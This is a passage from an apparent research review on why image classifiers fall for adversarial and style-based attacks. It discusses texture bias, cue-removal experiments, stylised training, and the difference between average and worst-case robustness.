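| BagNet-9, which sees only 9 by 9 pixel patches | Ordinary | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | Stylised | 10.9% | 10.0% |

BagNet-9, which uses only local detail, classifies ImageNet images fairly well but does poorly when they are repainted in other styles. Training on stylised images raised the share of ResNet-50's choices that followed shape from 22% to 81%. It also made the network more robust to noise and contrast changes absent from its training, but less robust to blur.

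In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the interpretation. In the cue-conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, and it often includes colours and pieces of outline. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

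| Viewer | Less texture | No colour | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 92.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The older ResNet-50 depended most on local shape, and newer training methods greatly reduced that dependence. CLIP came closest to people on every test. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, while those trained on medical images depended more on colour, so recolouring would probably be an especially effective attack on many medical classifiers.

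This doesn't show that current models are safe from misleading textures, because removing a cue is a different test from replacing it with a false one. A network might classify images well without texture and still label another object with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. The smoothing was also only partial, since a nearly identical filter left about half the texture by Burgert and colleagues' measure.

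Texture bias most directly explains why Prabhu's patchwork cats and Bhattad and colleagues' borrowed textures fool classifiers, but it explains the other results less well. Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring attack keeps a photograph's lightness fixed, so most of the texture remains. The on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found in digits and clothes involved missing tails and collars, which are differences in shape. Texture bias also does not explain why invisible pixel changes affect a classifier's output.

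### Training on stylised images

If texture bias causes the errors, training on stylised images should help. Several 2025 studies found benefits, though not quite the ones needed to answer this question. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports that training on stylised ImageNet made both a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer extremely shape-biased, so the effect is not limited to convolutional networks.

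*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that training on stylised images made networks that label the parts of a scene more robust to adversarial attacks, most of all when an average of only a quarter or half of each image was restyled. The results varied a lot between runs.

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) tested corruptions such as noise and blur. On CIFAR-100, restyling some of the training images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 48.84% to 62.27%. Adding generated pictures and standard image alterations raised it to 71.56%. Restyling was more useful on generated pictures than on real ones, perhaps because it replaced the generator's unrealistic textures.

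Stylised training may improve robustness for reasons other than shape bias. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which stylisation improved robustness independently of shape bias. Applying the styles of random paintings to training images makes the training set more varied, and this variety alone may explain the gain.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

There is a further problem with using these results to predict how a network would fare against an art-style attack. Siedel and colleagues measure average accuracy over a set C of changes:

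average = E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

An attacker doesn't draw a style at random. Against someone who can try every style in C, the relevant number is

worst case = P( f(c(x)) = y for every c in C )

Suppose there are ten styles, and a classifier gets each photograph right in nine of them and wrong in one. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0% if an attacker can find the bad style for each photograph. Random testing was misleading in the same way on the spheres.

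*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) provides data for measuring worst-group accuracy, which falls between average and worst-case accuracy. It combines 20 styles with 20 classes in each of 12 image collections, which gives 4,800 groups, such as one kind of bird in one style. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, so it reveals when a style ruins a whole class, which an average can hide. But if the bad style in the example differs from photograph to photograph and is spread evenly, every group scores 90% even though worst-case accuracy is 0%.

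Even that worst case covers only a fixed list of styles. Xu and colleagues' attack searches a continuous range of style statistics, and it usually succeeded even against a network trained to resist it. High accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet would show that a network no longer depends on texture, but some textures could still make it misclassify images.

### Which explanations fit together

Several of these accounts could be true at once because they describe different things. Non-robust features are a property of the data, while superposition is a way networks store features. A tilted boundary and a "cat" set that fills most of image space could both result from that storage. Gorton and Lewis connect two of the accounts by suggesting that Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled images work as training data because the attack encodes overlapping combinations of useful features.

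These explanations conflict with the evidence or with each other only on narrower points. The idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets doesn't fit Paiton and colleagues' measurements, and a purely off-manifold account doesn't fit the errors found on the manifold. If vulnerability is mostly overfitting, as Tanay and Griffin suggest for the strongest adversarial examples, regularisation should remove it with little loss of accuracy. But if removing it means giving up predictive features, the network should lose some accuracy.

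Pixel robustness and a human-like use of shape and texture also seem to be separate properties. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested by removing cues, CLIP came closest to people, yet Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP accepts fill nearly all of pixel space. Adversarially trained networks resist pixel changes well but offer little resistance to style attacks. The two CLIP studies used different tests and possibly different versions of the model, but these results make a single cause for both kinds of error less likely.

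Some experiments that would separate the explanations need only existing tools:

| Experiment | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Change only the style statistics of photographs until a network errs, keep the wrong labels, and train a new network on them | Good accuracy on ordinary photographs would mean that the attack uses predictive features. Poor accuracy would point to flaws in one network. |
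| Run latent-code and style attacks on Salvatore and colleagues' 18 networks | If networks with smaller participation ratios also resist these attacks, exponential misalignment reaches beyond pixel changes. |
| Count the active features in style-attacked pictures, as Gorton and Lewis did for PGD | A similar jump would suggest interference. No jump would suggest that the network is following a misleading cue in the usual way. |
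| Search for the worst style against a network trained on stylised images | If few harmful styles remain, texture bias was the main cause. If many remain, changing the preferred cue was not enough. |

The relabelling experiment would have to avoid textures borrowed from the wrong class. Otherwise the new network could learn from visible evidence the attacker had added.
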